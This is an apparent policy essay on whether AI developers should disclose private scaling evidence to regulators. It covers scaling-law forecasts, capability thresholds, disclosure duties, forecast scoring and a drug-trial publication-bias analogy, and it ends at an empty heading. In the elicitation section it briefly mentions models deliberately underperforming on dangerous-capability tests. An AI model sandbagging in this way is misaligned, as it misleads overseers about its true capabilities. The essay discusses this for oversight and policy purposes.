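# Should AI developers have to disclose private scaling evidence to regulators?

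## What private scaling evidence is and what disclosing it could mean

Scaling evidence consists of the results an AI company gets from building or running a series of models of different sizes, the curves it fits to those results, and the predictions it draws from the curves about a larger model. Companies collect it mainly to decide how to spend money on their next big model. It also bears on safety, because a larger model may have a dangerous capability that smaller ones lack, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, helping someone make a biological weapon, or automating AI research. Most of this evidence stays private. The policy question is whether developers should have to register it or share it with an overseer. Developers here are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and an overseer is a public body that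 receives or inspects such evidence.

In September 2026, US law did not broadly require developers to publicly disclose alarming new capabilities that had not yet caused concrete harm (Merken and Scarcella, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, Reuters, 2026). A company that found such a capability in testing might have no clear obligation to tell the public unless there was also a data breach, an effect on investors, harm to consumers or a sector-specific reporting rule.

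### From small runs to a forecast

Developers can usually train their largest models only once, as *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) pointed out, so a company that picks the wrong settings finds out after it has paid for the run. To predict the result beforehand, it first trains a series of small models of increasing size, all by the same method. Each run uses a known amount of compute, the number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). After each run, the developer measures the loss, which is the model's average error in predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text kept out of its training, and often records test scores too. It then fits a curve to these results, extends the curve to the planned run, trains the large model and compares the result with the prediction.

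The fitted formula is called a scaling law. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the basic form, here with E for the floor:

L(C) = E + A·C^(-α)

L(C) is the loss of a model trained with compute C. E is the loss that would remain however much compute the developer used. A sets the size of the gap between L(C) and E, and the exponent α sets how fast that gap shrinks as compute grows.

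Suppose a developer trains three small models with 10^20, 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP and measures losses of 2.500, 2.294 and 2.131. The first tenfold increase in compute cut the loss by 0.206 and the second by 0.163, about 0.79 times as much. Under the formula, every tenfold increase multiplies the gap between the loss and its floor, E, by 10^(-α), so 10^(-α) is about 0.79 and α is about 0.1. The first increase therefore removed roughly a fifth of the gap, or 0.206, so the whole gap at 10^20 FLOP was about 1.0. That puts E at 1.5 and A at 100. The planned run will use 10^25 FLOP, a thousand times more than the largest small run, and its forecast loss is 1.5 + 100·(10^25)^(-0.1) = 1.5 + 0.316 = 1.816.

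A second analyst leaves out E and fits a straight line to the logarithms of the same numbers. The line passes within 0.01 of all three measured losses, so nothing looks wrong. But its exponent is about 0.035, and it forecasts a loss of 1.674 for the large run. On the first curve, reaching 1.674 would take about 400 times the compute of the planned run. These are toy numbers, but *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that leaving out the floor can easily make the exponent look less than half its true size.

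Developers mostly use more compute to train a bigger model or to train on more data, and many fit the effects of the two separately. For a model with N parameters (its adjustable numbers) trained on D tokens of text, compute is roughly 6·N·D, and the scaling law has one term that shrinks as N grows and another that shrinks as D grows. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the best-known version of this law and found that its predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened between the runs used to fit it and the runs it predicted.

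A model's loss also doesn't show what tasks it can do, so a second step has to link loss to task performance. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta trained small models with between 6×10^18 and 10^22 FLOP, used them to predict its flagship Llama 3 model's loss on questions from standard test sets, called benchmarks, and then related that loss to accuracy with the help of older, larger models. The forecast spanned four orders of magnitude and slightly underestimated the flagship's accuracy. Skill at hacking or biology may be much harder to forecast than performance on these ordinary benchmarks.

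### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and run time

Everything so far concerns pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now also scale two other things, and the evidence differs for each.

In reinforcement learning a model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single graphics processor) to find out whether this phase is predictable. They measured the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed. A pass rate cannot go above 100%, so they fitted an S-shaped curve:

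R(C) = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here R(C) is the pass rate after reinforcement-learning compute C, R₀ is the pass rate at the start, R_max is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which half the total gain is reached, and B sets the steepness. On a model with 8 billion parameters, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 100,000, and the later measurements followed it closely. That is a good result, but it is a twofold extrapolation within a single run, far smaller than the thousandfold extrapolation from a ladder of small models. They also found that different training methods have different ceilings, and that a method that performs better than others at small compute budgets can perform worse at large ones.

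The choice of curve matters here, as it did in the toy example. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve and a straight line to the same measurements, both against the logarithm of compute. Both matched the measurements well over the fitted range but diverged beyond it. Which one predicted later scores better depended on the training run and the benchmark.

The other addition is compute at run time, also called inference compute, which lets a finished model work longer on each problem without retraining. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with far larger token budgets than usual. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens per attempt added about 12 percentage points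 on average. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test that evaluators already run with large budgets, almost doubling the budget added 0.3 points. The results that matter most for an overseer come from 71 hacking exercises, where all ten models tested were still improving when they hit the limit of 50 million tokens. A score at one fixed budget can therefore understate what a model could do for someone willing to pay for more tokens, so McFadyen and colleagues want evaluators to report a curve of scores across budgets instead.

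Run-time compute also makes the size of a training run a weaker guide to how dangerous the resulting model is. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites work in which smaller models with well-allocated run-time compute beat larger ones on hard reasoning tasks. Caputo (2025) argues in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that regulators could roughly predict a model from its inputs while pretraining drove progress, but that the shift towards reasoning at run time makes this less reliable. A disclosure duty that covered only pretraining curves would have the same weakness, because it would miss gains from run-time compute.

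### What a scaling file would contain

A full file of scaling evidence would have five parts, and they differ a lot in bulk and in sensitivity.

- Raw runs: every model in the series with its size, data, compute, settings and measured results, including runs that crashed or that the developer stopped. This can be a lot of material. The Marin Community, an open project that publishes its training work, includes 3,737 runs in a single search over training settings for its Delphi models, and Marin Community's *About Delphi* (2026) describes each released model as one checkpoint in a much larger set.
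- Fitted curves, with the formula, the parameter values and a list of the runs the developer left out of the fit. Leaving runs out can be perfectly sound. Khatri and colleagues drop roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours because the fits are more stable without them. But a reader who does not know about the omission cannot judge it.
- Forecasts with dates and error bars. Li and Liu (2026), in *Meta Models*, froze a forecast for a public Marin run of 535 billion parameters on 25 August 2026, when the run was less than 4% complete. They attached a 90% interval, a range meant to contain nine out of ten later measurements. Marin's own scaling law for the run came without one, which leaves no agreed way to tell an ordinary miss from an alarming one.
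- Failed fits: the curves that the developer tried and dropped, and the tasks on which no curve worked. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company forecast scores on a set of programming problems but left out the 15 hardest, and it acknowledged that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.
- The training recipe, meaning the model's architecture, data mixture, settings and reinforcement-learning method. A scaling law is a local fit to one way of training, so a reader without the recipe cannot tell whether the large run is still on the curve that the small runs traced.

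The recipe is probably the most valuable part to a rival, but a regulator may gain more from the failed fits, because they show where the company's own forecasts fail and the company has little reason to volunteer them.

### Why it stays private, and why an overseer might want it early

When OpenAI released GPT-4, it withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method, citing both competition and safety. It did publish a chart of its loss forecast, but it rescaled the compute axis so that GPT-4 sat at 1 and omitted the curve's parameters. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) extracted the data points from the published image with automatic circle detection and fitted a new curve to them. Outside researchers generally have to reconstruct scaling evidence in roughly this way, from what companies publish. They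 can also study finished models, as *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) does by fitting a curve to the graduate-level science test scores of closed models whose compute is known. This method covers only existing models, so it cannot include a company's failed runs or its plans.

Disclosure could expose commercially sensitive information. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, notes that expected dates, compute and capability levels could give competitors insight into release plans, performance and costs. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, add that disclosure could alert rivals to a new pretraining run well before release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review, accepts that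 companies sometimes need to limit disclosure to protect trade secrets, but notes that low transparency makes the most advanced models harder for independent researchers and policymakers to study.

One reason for regulators not to wait until release, when they could test a finished model, is that companies use models before releasing them. Charnock and colleagues cite Anthropic's description of its Mythos model as widely used inside the company late in its development. Companies may also never release some models. In the interviews behind *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who clearly answered the question expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and 20% expected public deployment. The sample is small, but if that half is right, a regulator whose powers begin at release would have no power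 over those models.

Training can also be the risky stage. OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities that call for stronger safeguards. At the "Critical" threshold, it requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model. In August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that an upcoming model might meet that threshold for cybersecurity. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company put its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold and first gathered evidence from smaller-scale training and evaluations. Scaling evidence was part of the basis for deciding whether a run would go ahead, and an overseer that saw only finished models would get involved only after that decision.

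Early information also gives others time to prepare. Belfield argues that outside testers could plan their work and that cyber agencies could protect the training run from espionage. An overseer could also check the numbers against one another. A company that plans a model with 100 billion parameters, all of them active on every token, and 10 trillion tokens of training text would need about 6×10^24 FLOP. If it reports ten times that, the overseer could ask why. Belfield expects the burden to be light because companies already hold the information. That seems right for dates and compute but much less obvious for a file of thousands of runs. Belfield grants that scaling laws are not an exact science, so an early forecast could supplement tests of the finished model but not replace them.

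### Four possible duties

"Disclosure" can mean at least four different things, and an argument for one is often no argument for another.

| Duty | What the developer must do | Who sees the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Record a planned experiment or a prediction with a third party before anyone knows the result | Possibly nobody until the result is in |
| Confidential disclosure | Give results to an overseer that must keep them from the public and from rivals | The overseer |
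| Inspection on request | Keep the file and open it when the overseer asks | The overseer, for whatever it asks to see |
| Publication | Release the evidence to everyone | Everyone, rivals included |

Registering a prediction before a large training run ends prevents a developer from choosing its forecast after seeing the result. In the toy example, a developer with two curves could otherwise wait for the run to finish and then show whichever forecast, 1.816 or 1.674, came closer. The developer gives up very little by registering, since it could file the prediction sealed. OpenAI did something similar voluntarily for GPT-4. It registered predictions of the programming scores before training ended and hoped that the practice would become a common goal in the field. Under a legal duty, an outside party would also hold the prediction and a record of its date.

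Confidential disclosure goes further, because the overseer gets the failed fits as well as the headline forecast, but it only helps if the overseer has staff who can interpret them. Inspection is less of a burden on both sides, but the overseer has to guess what to ask for unless a register already lists the experiments. Publication lets the most people criticize the evidence but also reveals the most secrets. For internally used models, Charnock and colleagues suggest giving high-level summaries to the public and sensitive detail to regulators and trusted third parties.

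Which duty is worth having depends on several kinds of evidence. The first is how accurately small runs forecast dangerous capabilities, because if they cannot, an overseer will learn little from a register of predictions. Medicine has long experience of companies that hold private results. Comparisons between drug regulators' files and medical journals help show whether companies publish a flattering selection when they are free to choose. The history of clinical trial registries bears on whether registration alone prevents this, and the practice of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on whether an agency can obtain raw company data, check it and keep it confidential. Economic models address the risk that a company required to disclose what it finds may investigate less. The possible harm to trade secrets and security counts most heavily against publication, and somewhat against any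 duty that puts training methods on a government server. Existing AI rules, and the cases of 2026 in which governments learned of new capabilities early, late or by accident, bear on how much a new duty would add to what overseers already get. Experts' proposals and surveys show which of the four duties have informed support, and how strong it is.

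## How well scaling experiments predict dangerous capabilities

Requiring developers to disclose scaling evidence has little point unless the evidence helps someone predict the next model. It clearly helps predict loss, but the published results are much weaker for the capabilities that worry governments, and the reasons for that gap affect what regulators should ask for.

### GPT-4 and the dispute over sudden abilities

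The best-known successful predictions from scaling experiments are OpenAI's 2023 forecasts for GPT-4. The company predicted the model's final loss very closely by fitting a power law with a floor to runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It then used runs of up to a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to forecast a skill, writing correct code for a set of short Python problems. It forecast the average logarithm of the pass rate, which followed a power law even though results on single problems could get worse with scale. Most of these forecasts were accurate too.

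The logarithm of the pass rate is defined only if the small models sometimes succeed. The 15 hard problems that OpenAI left out most resemble a dangerous capability, since the worrying case is a skill that small models seem to lack altogether. Running more attempts helps only up to a point. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) explains that n samples will almost always contain no instances of a behavior whose rate is far below 1/n, so a rate of 10^-10 looks the same as a rate of 10^-20.

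OpenAI also reported a case in which the trend among smaller models was misleading. On hindsight neglect, a task that tests whether a model judges a bet by its odds or by its outcome, earlier models had performed worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei and colleagues (2022) collected many abilities that smaller models lacked and larger ones had. They plotted test scores against training compute for several families of models. GPT-3's arithmetic score, for example, stayed near zero until about 2×10^22 FLOP and then rose sharply. Wei and colleagues called such abilities emergent and argued that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from smaller models' scores.

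Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that apparent sudden jumps in ability as models grow come from how the tests are scored. More than 92% of the emergent abilities identified on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under two all-or-nothing measures, one of which was whether the whole answer matched exactly. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct one, performance improved smoothly with model size instead of jumping suddenly.

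A toy example shows how both papers can be right. Suppose a cyberattack takes 50 steps and fails if the model gets any one of them wrong. As reliability per step rises from 90% to 95% to 98%, success on the whole attack goes from 0.5% to 8% to 36%. One more percentage point per step, to 99%, takes it to 61%. The per-step measure improves gently and is easier to forecast, as Schaeffer and colleagues would expect. But an overseer cares about whole attacks, and there a forecast that is one point off per step can be 25 points off. (Real AI agents can also notice a mistake and try again, which makes the link between the two measures harder to model than this.)

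### Ordinary tests are already hard to forecast

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often the step from loss to skill works at all. They went back to an earlier project that had scored its models on 46 standard tests. In the well-behaved case, a model's score follows its loss through a simple formula:

score = a·exp(c·loss) + b

A researcher can fit a, b and c on small models and use them to predict a larger model's score. Scores followed a simple curve on only 18 of the 46 tests (39%). On the other 28, they fell with scale, changed direction, jumped, showed no trend or were too noisy to use. The 39% figure doesn't measure the size of forecast errors, and a better formula might fit some of the jumps.

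The results depended on details of the setup. On a test of conversational question answering, the ranking of two training datasets flipped when the researchers measured loss on program code instead of web text. They also compared ten tests used by two separate projects and found that three showed different trends. Scores on a commonsense test, for example, rose and fell with scale in one project but followed a clean curve in the other. Lourie and colleagues grant that their data come from only two projects and that better methods may overcome some of these problems.

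Small models can be hard to learn from partly because they are very sensitive to their training settings, so a search that tries few combinations mostly measures bad ones. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted scaling laws for loss to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on a model of 268 million. They varied how many combinations of settings they tried at each size. With 4 combinations no scaling law was visible, and with 16 they couldn't estimate one reliably. With 64 the law was visible but imprecise, and it became accurate only with 256. An overseer who saw results from only four combinations per size could conclude in good faith that no law existed, so developers should have to report how many combinations they tried.

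Careful tuning did not make long extrapolations reliable. The researchers fitted the law several times, each time to a fresh sample of 128 runs at each of four sizes. The curves agreed near the data but diverged farther from it, mainly because each sample gave a different estimate of the floor.

The most important result for disclosure is probably that models with the same loss tend to have the same abilities only if the developer keeps the training data fixed. Lourie and colleagues warn that changing the data breaks this link and limits how well small experiments can predict what happens at large scale. Companies commonly change their data between generations of models, so this condition will often fail for the forecasts an overseer wants.

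### From a loss forecast to a forecast of hacking skill

Suppose a developer wants to predict what share of a set of hacking exercises its next model will solve. It can start by forecasting the model's loss, which is one of the easiest quantities in the field to predict. Loss is averaged over a huge amount of text, so most of the noise cancels out, and even a tiny model gets a meaningful value. Each step in getting from the loss forecast to a predicted hacking score adds error.

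The developer first has to choose a metric. If it counts only complete attacks, the small models may all score zero, leaving no trend to fit. If it gives partial credit, the curve is smoother, but the developer has to guess how partial progress translates into complete attacks.

Forecasts also depend on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its best performance. In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, a post for the research organization GovAI, Chan notes that researchers discovered only after GPT-3's release that it performed considerably better when prompted to reason in steps. A forecast made before that discovery would have been too low even if its scaling curve was accurate. A model may also underperform deliberately. The assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes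 a section on this possibility.

A model's score also depends on its tools. With web search or the ability to run code, a model can do things it can't do in a plain chat window, and users will attach tools the developer never tried. Chan suggests imitating this by varying the tools between rounds of testing.

Post-training, the training that follows pretraining, is a bigger problem because a ladder of pretraining runs contains no information about it. A developer would need a second ladder for post-training. Khatri and colleagues found that reinforcement-learning methods differ in the maximum performance they can reach, so a forecast from the second ladder would hold only for the method used in its runs.

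Last, the developer has to state how many tokens the model may use on each exercise, since scores can keep rising with the token budget, as they did in the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests. Otherwise, the developer could make the predicted score come true or not by changing the budget afterwards.

Those tests used finished models, as did Epoch AI's June 2026 review *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, which put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws. Results like these show how hacking skill grows with effort and over time, but not how well a developer could have predicted it from small runs. Evidence from ordinary tests gives some reason for pessimism about such predictions, since hacking depends more on tools and long chains of steps than a multiple-choice exam does.

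### How a small error moves the predicted crossing

Safety policies often use capability thresholds, so developers naturally want to know how much compute it will take to cross one. That is nearly the hardest capability question to answer with scaling experiments.

Take a developer that tests its small models on 100 hacking exercises and has promised stronger safeguards for any model that solves 60. A run of 10^22 FLOP solves 10 exercises and a run of 10^24 FLOP solves 30, a gain of 10 for every tenfold increase in compute. On a straight line, the score reaches 60 after three more tenfold increases, at 10^27 FLOP. In general:

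log₁₀(C*/C₀) = (T − S₀)/m

C* is the compute at which the score reaches the threshold T, C₀ is the compute used in the largest small run, S₀ is that run's score, and m is the gain in score for each tenfold increase in compute.

The smallest model could easily have solved 6 or 14 exercises by chance, because with a true success rate of 10% on 100 independent exercises, the standard deviation is 3 exercises.

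| Smallest model's score | Gain per tenfold increase | Compute at which the score reaches 60 | Forecast score at 5×10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12 | 3.2×10^26 FLOP | 62 |
| 10 | 10 | 10^27 FLOP | 57 |
| 14 | 8 | 5.6×10^27 FLOP | 52 |

If the estimated slope is off by up to 20% in either direction, the predicted crossing could fall anywhere in an 18-fold range of compute. That would be about two years of uncertainty if the compute used in the developer's training runs grew fourfold a year. The slope has this much influence because it is in the denominator of an exponent. A real ladder would have more than two runs, which would reduce this error, but the example also doesn't account for the possibility that the true curve might bend.

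The forecasts in the last column are much better. For a planned run of 5×10^26 FLOP, the same three slopes give scores between 52 and 62. This range doesn't settle whether the run will cross the threshold, but it is narrow enough to be useful. A rule should therefore require developers to predict the score of a specific planned run, with an error range. If it instead requires them to predict when a threshold will be crossed, even developers who do everything properly will be wrong by large factors.

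### Rare behavior in a finished model

Some dangers come less from new skills than from outputs too rare to appear in testing. A model might refuse in every test to explain how to make a toxic gas, yet explain it to one of millions of users. Jones, Tong and colleagues tried to forecast such outputs from small samples in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), a study led by researchers at Anthropic.

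Their method starts by measuring, for each test query, the probability p that the model gives a harmful answer. This is more informative than a single answer, because a query that fails today may have a one-in-ten-thousand chance of working. They then convert p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

For the most dangerous queries, the score should rise by a constant amount with every tenfold increase in the number of queries. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it. Suppose, for illustration, that the worst of 100 queries succeeds with probability 10^-6 and the worst of 1,000 with probability 10^-4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and it should shrink by a third again with each further tenfold increase. The worst of 10,000 queries would then succeed about once in 460 tries, and the worst of 100,000 about once in 60.

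Jones and colleagues tested forecasts of dangerous behavior in two Claude models and their base versions, using requests about 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method, and a forecast that is too low makes a model look safer than it is.

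The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% describe the same set of forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

This method also has a narrower purpose than a scaling law for capabilities. It predicts how the same model will behave over more queries from the same kind of user, and it can't be used to predict what a larger model will do. The simulated attackers did not adapt to refusals. Forecasts of this kind would be a good addition to a file on a model close to release. Even finding examples of rare behavior efficiently remains difficult. *PosteriorBench* (2026), a benchmark for that task, reports that no earlier training method beat the simple baseline of collecting genuine examples by brute force and fine-tuning the model on them.

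### Trends across the industry

Outsiders can't see the companies' small runs, but they can plot the scores of finished models against time. Epoch AI, a research organization, combines scores from many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch fitted a line to the 13 models released from September 2024 to June 2026 that held the record when they came out, and found that scores rose 14 points a year.

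That line is a fair test because Epoch used data from 1 September 2026 and published its forecast week by week. For 12 November it predicted a best score of 168, with a 90% interval from 164.5 to 174.1. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 put it at 174, a record. That score was six points above the central forecast, or about five months early, and at the top of the interval. The result is a reason to ask Anthropic what changed, but it doesn't refute the trend, since roughly one model in twenty should land above the interval.

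The older trend was a much worse predictor. Before models that reason at length arrived in late 2024, the record rose by about 6 points a year. Extending that trend to November 2026 gives a score of roughly 146, which GPT-5 had already passed in August 2025. The earlier data showed no sign of the acceleration, which roughly coincided with the companies' turn to reinforcement learning. The companies' own experiments probably did show signs of it, which is one of the better arguments for giving an overseer access to those experiments.

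Forecasts based on the length of tasks that models can complete have similar limits. METR, a research organization, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes about half the time. METR estimated in 2025 that the horizon had doubled about every seven months. Epoch AI finds that this trend sped up by 40% around October 2024. That shortens the doubling time to five months, which means the horizon would grow about 28-fold over two years instead of 11-fold. A trend also becomes less useful once the tasks used to measure it are too easy for the best models. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes models that complete software tasks worth a full day of professional work and improve too fast for the measurements to keep up.

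Neither measure directly shows how dangerous a model is. Epoch AI calls the absolute slope of its index meaningless and treats only changes in slope as informative. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch's staff. All six, including the two at the top of the index, fell short of what Epoch expects of an employee. A regulator that knew only a model's index score would know little about its practical skill at any particular job, including hacking.

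According to Decrypt's October 2026 article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, Google DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, but its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above that trend. The company attributed this to more compute and more organizational investment. The model's safety report concludes that AI had not significantly accelerated the company's research from end to end.

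Yet in a *Financial Times* interview published on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the recent gains (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). The two accounts might be compatible, since the interview covered later models and AI's help can matter without speeding up the whole process, but outsiders can't settle the question. An overseer with the index, the compute for each model and the scaling curves could at least work out how much of Argon's extra score the extra compute explains.

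### Scoring the forecasters

If forecasts vary this much in quality, a regulator needs a way to tell which developers' forecasts to trust. Chan proposes prediction evaluations. A developer submits a model with its test results. The regulator writes further tests of the same general kind, describes them to the developer without letting it run them, and asks it to predict, yes or no, whether the model will pass each one. Then someone runs the tests. A developer that does little better than a coin flip doesn't understand how its results generalize, and the regulator could require more testing or closer monitoring, or delay the release.

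Chan means new tests on an existing model. For scaling evidence, the developer would instead use small models to predict a large model's capabilities, as OpenAI did when it registered predictions of GPT-4's coding performance.

Chan also suggests comparing the developer's forecasts with those of a control group that knows only basic facts such as the model's size and training compute. This comes close to measuring the value of private scaling evidence. The evidence, and a duty to share it, have real value if a company with thousands of private runs forecasts much better than outsiders who extend a public trend line. If the company can't beat them, an overseer learns little more from its forecasts than from public ones such as Epoch's.

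Chan acknowledges two objections. The first is that a regulator that doubts a developer's tests could run more tests and skip the predictions. This is a good objection for a finished model but a weak one for a planned run, because there is nothing to test yet. The second is that everyone may predict badly, in which case the scores won't separate good developers from bad ones.

Underestimating a dangerous capability is worse for society than overestimating it, but a regulator that punishes underestimates more gives developers an incentive to exaggerate. Chan suggests also grading the reasoning, or looking for consistent overestimation. A regulator could also ask for probabilities and score them by their squared error, known as the Brier score, where lower is better. If a model crosses a threshold, a developer that gave a 10% chance of this scores 0.81, and one that gave 60% scores 0.16. A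 developer gets the best expected score by stating its honest probability. The regulator can then be cautious in how it acts on the forecast, for instance by requiring safeguards whenever the stated chance exceeds 10%. Developers would still have some reason to stay below 10%, so the penalties for bad scores would need to be large enough to deter them.

It is also hard to judge a forecast without knowing the assumptions behind it. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that regulation should make developers identify and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, including any inference about future models. A developer might assume, for example, that the test tasks are good stand-ins for the real danger, or that the testers elicited the model's full ability.

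In 2026 experiments on small models, Lourie and colleagues compared two designs that differ in where the network rescales its internal signals. When they let each design have its own loss floor, one seemed to overtake the other at very large scale. When they assumed a common floor, the other stayed ahead. Both results came from the same data, so a reader who saw only one of the two curves would not have known that the conclusion depended on the assumption about the floor.

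Barnett and Thiergart go further and would halt development if a developer can't adequately justify its assumptions. They also think that many of the assumptions can't currently be justified well, so their rule might stop a lot of work. One can support requiring developers to declare their assumptions without supporting the halt. In the hacking example, the developer would write down that it expects results to follow a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of compute, that the training data will stay the same, and which tools and token budget the model will get. If the forecast is wrong, the overseer then has a short list of possible causes to check.

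### What a record of errors is good for

Forecasts that often miss can still be useful if someone records the misses, because past errors can be used to set a safety margin even if the fitted curve is wrong. Suppose a developer has filed nine forecasts of hacking scores, and the worst underestimate was 6 points. If the next run resembles the earlier ones, there is about a one in ten chance that its forecast will be too low by more than 6 points. In the example above, the central forecast for the planned run was 57 and the threshold was 60. Adding 6 gives 63, so the developer should have the stronger safeguards ready before the run starts, even though its best guess is that the model will score below the threshold.

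A developer whose models repeatedly turn out more capable than it predicted is probably making a systematic error, perhaps from weak elicitation or from leaving post-training gains out of its scaling experiments. If several companies underestimate the same skill around the same time, the more likely explanation is a new technique that works for all of them. An overseer with records from several companies could spot this pattern, which no company could see from its own records alone.

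Forecasting can't replace direct tests for skills with no usable trend, so the regulator should ask the developer to pause partway through a training run and check for them. Zero scores on all the small models are weak evidence of safety, because the models may succeed too rarely for the sample to detect.

Past forecast errors don't show how large the errors will be after the trend changes. Someone who had tracked the index's errors up to mid-2024 would have set a margin of a few points, but by November 2026 the old trend line was 28 points too low. A developer that switches to a new training method should therefore have to disclose the switch and widen its error margins, because its earlier record no longer applies.

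The record of forecasts also has to be complete. If a developer makes ten forecasts and shows the overseer only the six that came closest, it will look more accurate than it is, and error margins computed from those six will be too small.

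## What regulators' files revealed about selective publication

No one can measure how much selective publication has distorted a company's published record without seeing the results it left out. Medical researchers have been able to measure this because drug companies file their trials with regulators whether or not they publish them.

To detect selective publication, researchers take every trial of a drug that the regulator has on file, look for each one in the medical journals, and compare the two versions. The FDA's files are suitable because companies must register every trial they intend to use in support of a drug, state in advance how they will analyze the data, and later report results by that method. Because the list of trials predates the results, researchers can see which trials never reached a journal. *Effectiveness of antidepressants*, a 2008 commentary, adds that regulatory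 review leaves companies less room to distort the analysis.

### Seventy-four antidepressant trials

*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) applied this method to 12 antidepressants that the FDA had approved since 1987. The files contained 74 short-term trials against placebo, with 12,564 patients.

The researchers recorded the FDA's verdict on each trial. A trial was positive if the drug beat placebo on the primary outcome, the main measure chosen before the study began. Some were questionable, for instance because the drug failed to beat placebo on the primary outcome but did well on several secondary ones. The researchers then searched databases and reference lists for a matching article. If they found none, they asked the manufacturer, eventually by certified letter with a deadline. From each article,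 they took the first comparison of drug and placebo that a reader would come to.

| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published in line with the verdict | Published as positive despite the verdict | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

A doctor who read every article would have counted 48 of 51 trials as positive, or 94%. The FDA judged 38 of 74 to be positive, or 51%. None of the 11 recast trials had a statistically significant result on its primary outcome. Nine of the articles omitted that result, and the other two gave more prominence to a more favorable result.

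Turner and colleagues also measured how much this exaggerated the drugs' benefit. They used a standard effect size:

g = (average improvement on the drug − average improvement on placebo) / standard deviation

The effect size was 0.31 in the full FDA data and 0.41 in the journal articles, which is 32% higher. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. The journal articles overstated the benefit of all 12 drugs, by 11% to 69%.

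The inflation can be roughly divided between two causes. In the FDA's data, the published trials had an average effect of 0.37, so leaving out the unpublished trials raised the figure from 0.31 to 0.37. More flattering analysis of the published trials then raised it to 0.41. If a rule had forced companies to publish every trial but let them choose the analysis afterwards, about two-fifths of the inflation could have remained, or more if companies had also analyzed the extra trials favorably.

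All 12 drugs still beat placebo when the researchers pooled every trial, so the journals exaggerated a real effect. The study counted some trials as unpublished even though they had appeared in articles that combined several studies. The researchers also couldn't tell whether companies had failed to submit the bad results or journals had rejected them. That doubt wouldn't arise with an AI company's own safety report, because the company alone decides what goes into it.

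The gaps also varied widely between drugs. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, which reuses the same data, puts the share of unpublished trials at zero for fluoxetine (Prozac), 60% for sertraline (Zoloft) and 67% for bupropion. Even a reader who knew that published trials overstated how well antidepressants worked couldn't have corrected the estimate for any particular drug.

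### Newer drugs, less distortion

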